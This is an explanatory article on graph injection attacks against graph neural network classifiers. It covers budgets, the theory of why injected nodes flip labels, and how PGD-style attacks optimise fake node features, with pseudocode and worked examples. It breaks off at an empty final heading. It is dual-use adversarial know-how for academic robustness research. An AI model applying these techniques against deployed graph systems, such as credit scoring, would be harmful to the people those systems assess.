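# Graph injection attacks on node classification: how PGD, TDGIA and MetaGIA work, and how attack budgets change their effect

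## What is a graph injection attack?

A graph injection attack (GIA) adds new nodes to a graph to make a machine-learning model mislabel nodes that were already there. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and links but leaves every existing node and link unchanged. The attack targets graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify a node from its own features and those of its neighbours, so linking new nodes to an existing one can change its predicted label.

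Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, mention credit scoring as one use of such models. A person's links to other users feed into the score, so a criminal can gain by connecting to people with good credit. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, explain the threat with a simpler example, a citation graph. Each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and the model predicts each paper's subject. An outsider can hardly change a published paper, but publishing a few fake ones is much easier. If the fake papers cite the right work and contain the right words, a GNN may assign genuine papers to the wrong subject.

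### Node classification and message passing

In node classification, some nodes in a graph have known labels and a model predicts the rest. Predicting the subject of each paper in a citation graph is an example. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most of the attack literature starts from. One of their test sets, Cora, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and seven subject classes. Each paper has a list of 1,433 numbers derived from its words. Kipf and Welling trained the GCN on only 20 labelled papers per class.

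They also treated citations as undirected links, so a fake paper that cites a real one becomes its neighbour, even though the real paper never cited it. The attacker therefore needs only a reference list to connect a fake paper to real ones.

A GNN uses links through message passing. In each layer, the network replaces every node's vector of numbers with a combination of that vector and its neighbours' vectors, and then applies a transformation that it learned in training. GNNs differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. For a GCN, the new vector of node $v$ is

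$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\deg(u)\deg(v)}}\; h_u^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\Big).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ layers, $h_v^{(0)}$ holds its original features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Kipf and Welling link every node to itself, so $\deg(v)$ is the number of neighbours plus one.

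The fraction in the formula sets how much each neighbour counts. If a paper has three links and its neighbour has eight, their degrees are 4 and 9, so the neighbour's vector has weight $1/\sqrt{36}$, or one sixth, while the paper's own vector has weight one quarter. If the neighbour had 99 links instead of eight, its weight would drop to one twentieth. A neighbour's vector therefore gets more weight when both nodes have few other links. Other GNNs use a plain average, in which every neighbour of $v$ has weight $1/\deg(v)$ however many links it has.

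Kipf and Welling's standard model stacks two such layers. Written for all nodes at once, with $X$ for the table of features and $\hat A$ for the table of link weights, it is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big).$$

The softmax function turns the final numbers for each paper into probabilities over the subjects, and the model predicts the most probable one. With two layers, a paper's prediction depends on everything within two links of it.

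### The formal definition

A graph with $N$ nodes consists of an adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and the feature matrix $X$, with one row per node. An attacker who injects $N_I$ nodes makes both matrices larger:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^{\top} & C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The block $B$ contains the links between old and new nodes, $C$ contains the links among new nodes, and $X_I$ contains the new nodes' features. The attacker controls only these three blocks, so $A$ and $X$ remain unchanged in the attacked graph.

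Zou and colleagues state the goal as a count. Let $M$ be the model, $T$ the set of target nodes, and $y_i$ the correct label of node $i$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{B,\,C,\,X_I}\ \big|\{\, i \in T : M(A',X')_i = y_i \,\}\big|$$

or, in words, to leave as few target nodes as possible with the right label. In practice attackers optimise a smooth substitute, such as the probability that the model gives to the right label, because a count has no useful gradient (the direction in which a small change of the inputs moves the result fastest).

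Without limits the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could bury the graph in fakes. Three limits are standard:

- The node budget $b$ caps the number of injected nodes, $N_I \le b$.
- The degree budget $d$ caps the links of each injected node.
- The feature range sets the smallest and largest values that an injected node's features may take.

The node and degree budgets together limit the attacker to at most $b \times d$ links. The maximum is lower if injected nodes link to one another, because each such link counts toward the degree of both nodes.

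An attack that injects few nodes can still add many edges. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common test suite for attacks and defences, usually called GRB. Its sample code for Cora lets the attacker inject 20 papers with up to 20 links each into a version of the graph with 2,680 papers and 5,148 links. This increases the number of papers by less than 1%, but it can add 400 links, nearly 8% of the original number. Readers therefore need to know the degree budget as well as the percentage of injected nodes to judge the size of an attack.

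The limit on feature values is loose. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lets every entry of an injected node's features lie anywhere between the smallest and largest entries in the whole original feature matrix. A fake paper can therefore have a value in one position that no real paper has there, as long as some real paper reaches it in another position. The limit also doesn't restrict combinations of values, and a fake paper need not resemble the papers it cites. Some defences therefore ignore links between dissimilar nodes.

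Wang, Luo and colleagues set stricter rules for fake nodes whose features are either present or absent, like words in a document. A fake node could combine two features only if some real node already had both, and it had to have the same number of features as the average real node. These rules suit word lists, but GRB's version of Cora replaces the word list with 302 continuous numbers per paper, which an attacker can adjust in small steps along a gradient.

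### How injection differs from modification

Most earlier attacks on GNNs were graph modification attacks (GMAs), in which the attacker adds or deletes links between existing nodes or edits their features. The budget limits how much the attacker can change the original $A$ and $X$. In the citation graph, a modification attack would mean rewriting the reference lists or text of published papers. On a social network, it would mean breaking into other people's accounts or the server. Zheng and colleagues call modification possible in theory but difficult in practice because it requires authority over the target nodes. Injection requires only the access that any new author or user has.

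Chen and colleagues proved that an injection attack can do at least as much damage as the best modification attack with an equal or smaller budget, even though the injecting attacker has no control over the old nodes. The proof assumes a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions and without any defence. Where a modification attack would add a link between two old nodes, the injection attack places a new node between them, with features that have the same effect on the prediction. The attacker can then tune those features to do more harm. The comparison somewhat favours injection, because one unit of budget covers a single changed link or feature in a modification attack but a whole node, with several links and a full set of features, in an injection attack.

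*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) still uses this definition, under the name "node injection attack". The attacker may add a limited number of nodes but may not alter any original structure.

### When the attack happens, and what the attacker knows

The same fake papers can do their harm at two different moments. In an evasion attack, the defender has already trained the model on clean data, and the fakes arrive when the model is in use. In a poisoning attack, the fakes are in the data from which the model learns. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $f_\theta$ for the model with those weights, $G_{\text{train}}$ for the clean training graph and $G'$ for the attacked graph. The weights that the attacker faces are

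$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G_{\text{train}})\big) \ \text{(evasion)}, \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big) \ \text{(poisoning)},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training error. Under evasion the weights stay fixed while the attacker works. Under poisoning every change to a fake paper also changes the model, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. Poisoning also gives the attacker an extra tool, because fake nodes in the training data can carry false labels.

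Zheng and colleagues object to the requirement, in earlier work on poisoning by modification, that changes be "unnoticeable", meaning that the attacked graph should stay close to the original. They argue that a defender who has the original graph can simply train on it, while a defender who lacks it has nothing to compare the attacked graph with. Their own benchmark uses evasion against a model that has already been trained and deployed and whose details are private, which they consider the more common situation in the real world.

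In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its architecture, weights and defences, while a black-box attacker knows none of this but does know the graph. In GRB, the attacker may see every node, link and feature, and all labels except those of the test nodes, and may also query the target model for a limited number of predictions. This much access is more realistic for a public citation graph than for a private social network.

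An attack's success also depends on whether the defender saw the test nodes during training. In transductive training, the model has access to the whole graph from the start, except for the test labels. In inductive training, the test nodes are absent until the model is in use. For example, a classifier trained on last year's papers and applied to this year's is inductive, and fake papers would arrive mixed in with the new genuine ones. In the transductive case, a defender can defeat an evasion attack by remembering every genuine node and treating any other node as injected.

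A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients on a model that is out of reach. The usual answer is a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains and attacks instead, and Zou and colleagues describe the routine:

1. Train a GNN of the attacker's own on the known graph and the known labels.
2. Use it to predict labels for the target nodes. These predictions stand in for the true labels, which the attacker lacks.
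3. Choose links and features for the injected nodes so that the surrogate gives the targets other labels.
4. Add the finished nodes to the real graph and let the target model classify it.

The last step works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. Attackers most often use a GCN as the surrogate. Zou and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate on a large citation graph and found that attacks built on a GCN transferred best to other models.

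In the third step, the attacker usually chooses the links first and then optimises the features, because links are yes-or-no choices with a huge number of possible combinations, while features can change smoothly. The three attacks most often used in tests differ mainly in how they choose links. PGD (projected gradient descent) places them at random, TDGIA (topological defective graph injection attack) links the new nodes to the existing nodes that are easiest to disturb, and MetaGIA picks links using gradients taken through the feature optimisation.

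Unless otherwise noted, the attacks below happen at test time against an inductively trained model, and the attacker has no access to the target and uses a surrogate model instead.

### From fake accounts to KDD-CUP 2020

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) described *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* as the first work on attacking GCNs with added nodes. Their motivating example was social media, where registering fake accounts is far easier than breaking into real ones. Their basic greedy method starts with isolated, featureless fake nodes and at each step adds the one link and the one feature with the largest gradient.

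In one experiment on Cora, the attack targeted 100 randomly chosen papers and added fake papers equal to 2.5% of the graph, with about 10 links each. A GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3%. Fake papers with random links and features lowered it only to 79%, so most of the drop came from how the fakes were designed. The budget was generous, since about 68 fake papers with 10 links each can give every target almost seven new links, and the average paper in the graph has four. These were test-time attacks, made after the GCN was trained, but accuracy was similarly low when the GCN was retrained with the fakes included.

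The next two methods were poisoning attacks. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented NIPA (node injection poisoning attack), which learns by trial and error where to put links. At each step it selects a fake node, links it to another node, and sets the fake node's label. It receives a reward of +1 if the error of a simulated classifier rises and −1 otherwise. Each fake node gets the average features of the real nodes plus random noise, so the features are not part of the search.

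On a citation graph of 2,810 papers, NIPA lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0% by injecting 1% extra nodes, and to 69.8% by injecting 10%. Random injection at 10% lowered it to 75.6%, so a large part of the damage at that size came from the number of mislabelled fake nodes. NIPA's search is also slow, and Zou and colleagues left NIPA out of their experiments because it could not handle large graphs.

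Wang, Luo and colleagues designed AFGSM (approximate fast gradient sign method) to be fast. It attacks one chosen node at a time. They replaced the GCN with a simplified version, $\hat A^2 X W$, that has no nonlinear function between the layers. This let them derive an approximate formula for good links and features instead of searching for them. Their budget limits the total number of injected links, counting each link between two fake nodes once.

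Injection became a standard problem with KDD-CUP 2020, a data-mining competition with a track for attacks and defences on a citation graph. THUDM's *GIAAD*, the organisers' later release of the contest data, describes the graph and the rules. The graph has 659,574 papers and 2,878,577 links, and 50,000 of the papers are targets. Each paper has 100 numerical features computed from the words of its title. An attacker may inject at most 500 fake papers with at most 100 links each, may link the fakes to one another, and must keep every feature value between −2 and 2.

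The 500 injected papers make up less than 0.1% of the graph. Their 50,000 possible links equal 1.7% of the original links, or exactly one per target paper, a much tighter budget than the seven per target in 2018. The feature limit was loose, since the real papers' values range only from −1.74 to 1.63.

Defenders soon made the official limits partly irrelevant. Most of the twelve best defences filtered out suspicious papers before classifying, such as those with more than 90 links or with any feature value above 0.4 in absolute value. An attacker who used the whole degree budget risked having the node filtered out, so Zou and colleagues later limited their attack to 88 links per node.

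The contest also showed that attacks can lose much of their effectiveness when they are transferred to defended models. According to Zou and colleagues, most of the leading attacks could lower a plain GCN's accuracy from 68.4% to below 35%. Against the twelve best defences, the strongest of hundreds of entries lowered average accuracy, weighted towards the more robust models, by only 3.7 points from 68.6%. Results on an undefended GCN, which earlier papers had mostly reported, were therefore a poor guide to results on defended models.

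The contest's transductive design was still flawed because it gave defenders the genuine test papers during training, so they could in principle memorise them and pick out the fakes. For GRB, Zheng and colleagues kept the contest's form of budget, which caps nodes, links per node and feature values, but removed the test nodes from the training graph.

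## Why can a new node change the predicted label of an old one?

Zou and colleagues proved that most GNNs are vulnerable to injection attacks simply because they use links between nodes. The number of new nodes an attacker needs, which the proof doesn't give, depends on how the model combines information from neighbours, how many neighbours the target already has, and how extreme the new nodes' features can be.

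### Any model that uses links is open to injection

The proof of Lemma 4.1 in the TDGIA paper makes two assumptions about the model. The first is that the model is permutation invariant, which means that renumbering the papers in a citation graph doesn't change any paper's predicted subject. The second is that the model uses links, which means that there are two graphs with the same papers and features but different links, in which some paper's predicted subject differs.

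The lemma concludes that injection can change at least one of the model's predictions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take two such graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$, with $N$ papers each. Let $i$ be a paper that the model labels "biology" in $G_1$ and "physics" in $G_2$.
2. Start from $G_1$ and inject a copy of every paper except $i$. Give these copies the links that the papers have in $G_2$, both to one another and to $i$.
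3. Now start from $G_2$ and inject copies with the links from $G_1$. Apart from the order of the nodes, the result is the same large graph as in step 2.
4. The model gives $i$ only one label in that large graph. The label can't be both "biology" and "physics", so at least one of the two injections changed it.

The fake papers in this proof have the features of real papers, so a limit on feature values would not stop the attack. But the proof requires $N-1$ fake papers, which nearly doubles the number of nodes in the graph. For Cora that would mean 2,707 fake papers, far more than the usual budgets allow. The proof also doesn't identify which of the two graphs is vulnerable, so it doesn't show that an attacker can change the predicted label of a particular paper in a particular graph.

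The lemma does not apply to a model that breaks either of its assumptions. In the transductive case, a defender can break the first by memorising the genuine nodes. A model that ignores links breaks the second, but is less accurate. On GRB's version of Cora, Chen and colleagues measured 61.75% accuracy for a network that uses only features, against about 85% for a GCN on the clean graph.

### How far one neighbour can move an average

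Suppose a node has $k$ neighbours whose vectors average to $\mu$, and an attacker adds one more neighbour with vector $x$. The new average is

$$\mu + \frac{x-\mu}{k+1}.$$

The shift grows with the difference between the new node and the existing neighbours, and shrinks as the number of neighbours rises. If $x$ were unbounded, a single new node could move the average to any value.

*Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to explain why GCNs are easy to attack. The paper applies a measure from statistics called the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad inputs that can cause an unlimited error. One bad input is enough to do this to a mean, but an attacker needs as many bad inputs as good ones to do it to a median.

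Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) made a similar argument in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, but pointed out that real attacks are limited. The feature range limits how far an injected node can shift the average. Experiments are needed to determine whether one injected node can shift it enough to change a label.

Adding a single link is often enough to change a node's predicted label. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and then tried every possible change of a single link at every node. Adding one link could flip the label of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, both citation graphs. Deleting one link could flip only about 14% in each, and an added link could flip all of those nodes too. One added link even changed the label of a Cora paper with 12 links, although every paper within two links of it shared its subject. The experiment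 was a modification attack because it changed links between existing nodes, but a target node receives an injected neighbour's message in the same way.

### A worked example: why degree matters

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. The model has one layer, which averages the contributions of a node's neighbours. It has no self-link, so a node's own features don't affect its prediction. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The predicted label changes from correct to wrong when the margin falls below zero.

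Let each honest neighbour contribute +1 to the margin. An injected neighbour contributes −1.5, the worst that the feature range allows. With $k$ honest and $m$ injected neighbours, the margin is

$$\frac{k-1.5\,m}{k+m},$$

which is negative once $m$ exceeds $k/1.5$.

| Injected edges | Margin of a node with 3 honest neighbours | Margin of a node with 30 honest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
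| 1 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.77 |
| 20 | −1.17 | 0.00 |
| 21 | −1.19 | −0.03 |

The node of degree 3 flips after 3 injected edges and the node of degree 30 after 21. An attacker with 1,200 edges can therefore flip 400 nodes of degree 3 but only 57 of degree 30. TDGIA's score for choosing targets is based on this difference. The two kinds of node would still need 3 and 21 edges if the model had a self-link and the node's own features added one more +1.

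Each injected neighbour's contribution of −1.5 matters as much as the degree. If a wider feature range allowed a contribution of −4, one edge would flip the node of degree 3, and eight would flip the node of degree 30. The same edge budget can therefore be harmless or very damaging, depending on the feature range.

### From an added link to an injected node

When a modification attack adds a link, the target's new neighbour is an existing node with fixed features. An injection attack has to use one node of its budget to add a new neighbour, but it can choose that node's features. Chen and colleagues' proof that injection can match the best modification attack (their Theorem 1) depends on being able to choose these features.

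The proof uses a linear GNN, $H^{(k)} = \hat A^k X\Theta$, where $k$ is now the number of layers and $\Theta$ holds the learned weights. Without nonlinear functions, a node's scores are a weighted sum of features, so we can calculate exactly what each new neighbour adds.

Suppose the modification attack links a target $u$ to an existing node $v$. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be their degrees before the attack, with the self-link included. In a one-layer model, the new link adds this term to the sum at $u$:

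$$\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}.$$

The injecting attacker instead places a new node $w$ between $u$ and $v$ and links it to both. With its self-link, $w$ has degree 3, so it adds

$$\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3\,(d_u+1)}}.$$

Both attacks raise the degree of $u$ by one, so all other terms in the sum are the same. The two attacks have an equal effect on $u$ if

$$X_w = \frac{\sqrt 3}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\,X_v.$$

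If $v$ had three links, then $d_v = 4$, and $w$ gets the features of $v$ multiplied by about 0.77. The factor is at most 1 if $v$ had at least one link, which is why the theorem excludes isolated nodes. The feature range includes zero, so a scaled-down copy of real features stays within it. After matching the modification attack, the attacker can adjust $X_w$ further to do more damage.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers by induction. For deleted links and edited features, they use a simpler replacement, a new node with a single link to $u$. They also explain that injection can sometimes use a smaller budget, because one new node can replace both an added link and a feature change, and the attacker can merge similar injected nodes.

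Chen and colleagues define the mapping as preserving the prediction at every old node, but the equation above guarantees this only at $u$. At $v$, the modification attack adds the features of $u$, while the injection attack adds those of $w$, so the prediction there can differ. This matters if the attacker also targets $v$, but not if $u$ is the only target.

The theorem's assumptions also limit what it says about real attacks:

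- Both attackers act optimally. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an injection attack with randomly placed links beats a well-designed modification attack.
- The model is linear. Chen and colleagues extend the result to ordinary GCNs only on average, and only if every path through the network is equally likely to be active.
- The model has no defence. A defender that ignores links between dissimilar nodes can reverse the ranking.
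- The number of links is not equal. Since $w$ has two links, the injection attack adds twice as many links as the attack it replaces.

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, measured how often one injected node is enough to make a GCN misclassify a target node. For each target, they added one node with one link and optimised it against an undefended GCN. The GCN then misclassified 100% of the targets in a network of Reddit posts, 98.60% in a network of Amazon products that people buy together, and 94.98% in Citeseer. Without an attack, it misclassified roughly 8% to 22% of test nodes. In Citeseer, where nodes are papers and their features record which words they contain, the success rate dropped to 86.97% when the fake paper could contain only as many words as the average real one. Each attack had a single target, so the results don't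 show that a few nodes can change the predictions for a whole graph.

### Why node and edge budgets are not interchangeable

An attacker can split 1,200 edges among 12 injected nodes with 100 edges each or 60 with 20 each. The choice matters because edges are unweighted, so an injected node can add only one edge to a given target. In the worked example, flipping a node of degree 30 takes 21 injected edges, which must come from 21 different injected nodes. With 12 injected nodes, the attacker can flip 400 nodes of degree 3 but none of degree 30, however many edges each injected node has. With 60, the attacker can flip either 400 nodes of degree 3 or 57 of degree 30.

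In a model with two or more layers, an injected node can also affect a target indirectly, by changing the representation of one of the target's neighbours. It can therefore affect more nodes than it links to, though the message is usually weaker when it arrives through a neighbour. In one example from Tao and colleagues, a single new node with a single link made the model misclassify nine Reddit posts.

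An injected node also has only one set of features, which it sends to all its neighbours. Features that push a biology paper towards physics may do nothing to a physics paper, so an attacker with few nodes has to compromise. Tao and colleagues saw a similar loss of effectiveness with G-NIA, a trained model that generates the injected node instead of optimising it separately for each attack. With one target per injected node, G-NIA caused misclassification rates of 99.90% on Reddit and 98.76% on the Amazon network. With three nearby targets per injected node, the rates were 92.62% and 95.42%, even though the node could have more links.

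A GCN adds a further trade-off. If an injected node has $d$ links, its message reaches a target $v$ with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d+1)\deg(v)}}.$$

Doubling the links per injected node, $d$, doubles the number of targets the node can reach but divides the weight of each link by about $\sqrt 2$ (slightly less because of the self-link). The total weight of $b$ injected nodes on targets of similar degree therefore grows roughly as $b\sqrt d$. Doubling $b$ doubles this total, while doubling $d$ raises it by only about 41%.

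For example, 20 nodes with 20 links each and 100 nodes with 4 links each both use 400 edges. Each edge in the second attack has about twice the weight, because $\sqrt{21/5}$ is about 2.05, so a fake paper with 20 links needs features about twice as extreme to have the same effect as one with 4 links. A fake paper with 4 links counts as much as a real neighbour with 4 links, which is the average in Cora.

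This penalty disappears in models that take a plain average, so concentrating the links on fewer nodes causes no loss of weight, and only the other two limits remain. The best way to use an edge budget therefore depends on the target model, which a black-box attacker can't see.

Experiments show only roughly which budget matters more. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ranks the number of injected nodes per target first and the number of links per node second, but its results don't clearly separate the two. Injecting three nodes per target lowered a GCN's accuracy to between 50% and 60% on all the graphs, while doubling the links per node lowered it to below 50% on Citeseer, and multiplying them by 2.5 did the same on Cora.

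## How does PGD choose injected nodes and edges?

PGD (projected gradient descent) links each new node to target nodes picked at random. It then uses gradients to adjust only the new nodes' features, in many small steps, so that a surrogate model misclassifies the targets.

The feature steps come from attacks on image classifiers, which change the pixels of a picture slightly so that a model mislabels it.

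### From FGSM to PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker may change every pixel of an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and uses the whole allowance at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the effect of each pixel on that error, and the sign function keeps only whether each effect is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by exactly $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the error.

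No attack within this limit damages a linear model more than FGSM. If the model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, FGSM moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

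In a nonlinear network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead used PGD, which takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

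The projection $\Pi_S$ returns the image to the allowed set $S$ whenever a step moves it outside. If the limit is $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the projection clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The attack increases the model's error, even though its name includes "descent".

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different images, but the model's error was nearly the same on all of them. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare exceptions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) cites later work that made such attacks more effective by adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes plain PGD as still the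 standard test for defences.

### The injection version

The attacker can move a fake paper's features anywhere in the feature range, because there is no original paper they have to stay close to, as there is when attacking an image.

Let $f$ be the surrogate model, $T$ the set of target nodes, and $\hat y_T$ the labels that $f$ predicts for them on the clean graph. With the enlarged adjacency matrix $A'$ fixed, each step is

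$$X_I^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[\ell,\,h]}\Big(X_I^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{X_I} L(f(A', X, X_I^{(t)})_T,\ \hat y_T)\big)\Big),$$

where $X_I^{(t)}$ holds the injected features after $t$ steps, and $\ell$ and $h$ are the ends of the feature range. The full attack is:

```
input: surrogate f, graph (A, X), targets T,
       node budget b, degree budget d, feature range [lo, hi],
       step size alpha, number of steps S

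y  = labels that f predicts for T on the clean graph
for each of the b new nodes:
    link it to d targets drawn at random from T
A' = adjacency matrix with the new links
XI = small random numbers, one row per new node

repeat S times:
    L  = error of f on T, given A', X and XI, measured against y
    G  = gradient of L with respect to XI
    XI = XI + alpha * sign(G)
    XI = clip(XI, lo, hi)

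return A', XI
```

The GRB benchmark suite implements the attack this way. Its code draws the starting features from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one tenth of the upper feature limit. It adds no edges between injected nodes, so it uses the whole edge budget to link injected nodes to targets.

Using the surrogate's predictions in place of the true labels makes the attack less effective on papers the surrogate misclassifies. A GCN correctly classifies roughly 85% of the papers in GRB's version of Cora. For the rest, the attack pushes the model away from a wrong label and may push it towards the right one.

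### One update on a two-feature node

In this made-up example, each paper has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the model classifies papers as biology or physics. It averages $2x_1 - x_2$ over a paper and its neighbours to get a score $m$, and assigns biology the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

A fake paper with features (−0.95, 0.30) cites paper A, a biology paper with two genuine neighbours. A and its genuine neighbours add 2.8 to the sum, and the fake paper adds $2(-0.95) - 0.30 = -2.2$. The score is therefore $0.6/4 = 0.15$, and the model's probability for biology is 53.7%.

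With the usual log loss, $L = -\ln p$, the gradient with respect to the fake paper's features is

$$-(1-p)\cdot\tfrac14\cdot(2,\,-1) = (-0.231,\ 0.116).$$

The signs are −1 and +1. With a step size of 0.1, the features become (−1.05, 0.40), and clipping changes them to (−1, 0.40). Before clipping, both features move by 0.1, although the first has twice as much influence. The score for A falls to 0.10 and the probability of biology falls to 52.5%.

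The first feature is now at its limit, but the second can keep rising. After five more steps, the second feature reaches 0.90, the score is −0.025, and the model labels A as physics.

Suppose the fake paper also cites B, a physics paper with one genuine neighbour, and that B and this neighbour add −1.0 to B's sum. Before the attack, the model gave B a 62% probability of being physics. With the fake paper at its starting features, the probability is 74.4%, because features that pull A towards physics do the same to B. The gradient for B is (0.171, −0.085), the opposite direction from A's. A's gradient is larger, so the step is the same as before, and B's probability of being physics rises to 75.6%, which means the link to B has made the model more confident in the right answer.

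Another problem is that the factor $1-p$ in the gradient is close to 1 for targets the model already gets badly wrong and close to 0 for those it confidently gets right. PGD can therefore keep attacking targets whose predicted labels have already flipped, which TDGIA's smoother loss is meant to prevent.

### Step sizes and FGSM in practice

Chen and colleagues used GRB's implementation with a step size of 0.01 and up to 500 steps, stopping early if the surrogate's accuracy on the targets did not improve for 100 steps. GRB's code lets the user choose the step size and number of steps. The benchmark's own experiments also used a step size of 0.01, with 1,000 steps on Cora and Citeseer, 2,000 on Flickr and Reddit, and 5,000 on Aminer, the citation graph from KDD-CUP 2020.

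These step counts are large relative to the distance a feature can move. In GRB's version of Cora, features range from −0.94 to 0.94, so a feature that starts at zero and always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after 94 steps. Further steps matter mainly for features whose gradient changes sign, for example because the gradients from different targets have opposite signs.

GRB runs the attack from a single random start and returns the features from the last step, even if an earlier step did more damage. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts make little difference for attacks on images, but this doesn't show that one run is enough here. Their restarts varied only the starting pixels, whereas a new run of the injection attack also draws new edges.

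GRB also includes an injection attack called FGSM, which takes many steps, unlike the original one-step FGSM. It has the same parameters as PGD and also links new nodes to random targets. The two attacks differ only in their starting features, and their results are almost identical. On Aminer, the ten most robust models in the benchmark had an average accuracy of 65.86% under PGD and 65.87% under FGSM. Chen and colleagues left FGSM out of their experiments because PGD handles nonlinear models better, which is a good reason to reject the one-step method but hardly applies to GRB's version.

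### Why PGD counts as a heuristic attack

Chen and colleagues classify an injection attack by how it places edges. They class PGD and TDGIA as heuristic attacks, and attacks such as MetaGIA as gradient-based. Most injection attacks update features with gradients, so the feature step would not separate them. Researchers often describe PGD as gradient-based, which is true of its feature updates.

This also means that "PGD" can refer to just the feature step of another attack. For example, Chen and colleagues used PGD to update the features in MetaGIA, which chooses its edges differently.

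An unrelated attack on graphs has the same name. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, used projected gradient descent to choose which links between existing nodes to add or delete. Theirs is a modification attack, and it leaves all features alone. It works as follows:

1. Give every pair of nodes a number $s$, where 1 means "change this link" and 0 means "leave it". Let $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that it has a useful gradient.
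2. Take a gradient step that lowers the attack's loss.
3. Project the result back onto the budget. If the numbers add up to more than the allowed number of changes, subtract the same amount from all of them and clip to the range from 0 to 1, choosing the amount so that the total equals the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and then treat each $s$ as a probability. Draw several random sets of changes and keep the most damaging one that fits the budget.

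For example, suppose three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the budget is one change. Subtracting 0.4 from each gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The attacker then draws sets of changes using these values as the pairs' probabilities, and discards any set with more than one change.

The graph-attack library greatx uses "PGD" for Xu and colleagues' method, while GRB uses the name for both an injection attack and a modification attack of a different design. A result for "PGD" on a graph is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states what the attack optimises.

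| Attack called PGD | What the gradient changes | How it sets the edges |
|---|---|---|
| Image attack of Mądry and colleagues | Pixels | No edges |
| Injection attack in GRB | Features of new nodes | Links new nodes to random targets |
| Modification attack in GRB | Features of target nodes | Changes existing links at random |
| Topology attack of Xu and colleagues | Links between existing nodes | Samples them from the optimised probabilities |

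### Running time

Chen and colleagues give the time cost of the injection attack as

$$O\big(b\,d + S\,F\,(b + N_T)\big),$$

where $F$ is the number of features per node, $N_T$ is the number of nodes close enough to a target to affect its prediction, and the other symbols are those of the pseudocode. The term $b\,d$ is the cost of placing the edges, and the rest is the cost of optimising the features.

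Nearly all the computation goes into the features. On Cora, Chen and colleagues injected 60 nodes with 20 links each, so $b\,d$ is 1,200. The feature term can reach about 414 million, with 500 steps, 302 features and at most 2,740 nodes.

GRB's timings show the same imbalance. On Aminer, an attack with random edges and random features took 13 seconds, while PGD took 953 seconds. On Reddit, the two attacks took 10 and 1,113 seconds.

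### What random edges waste and what they keep

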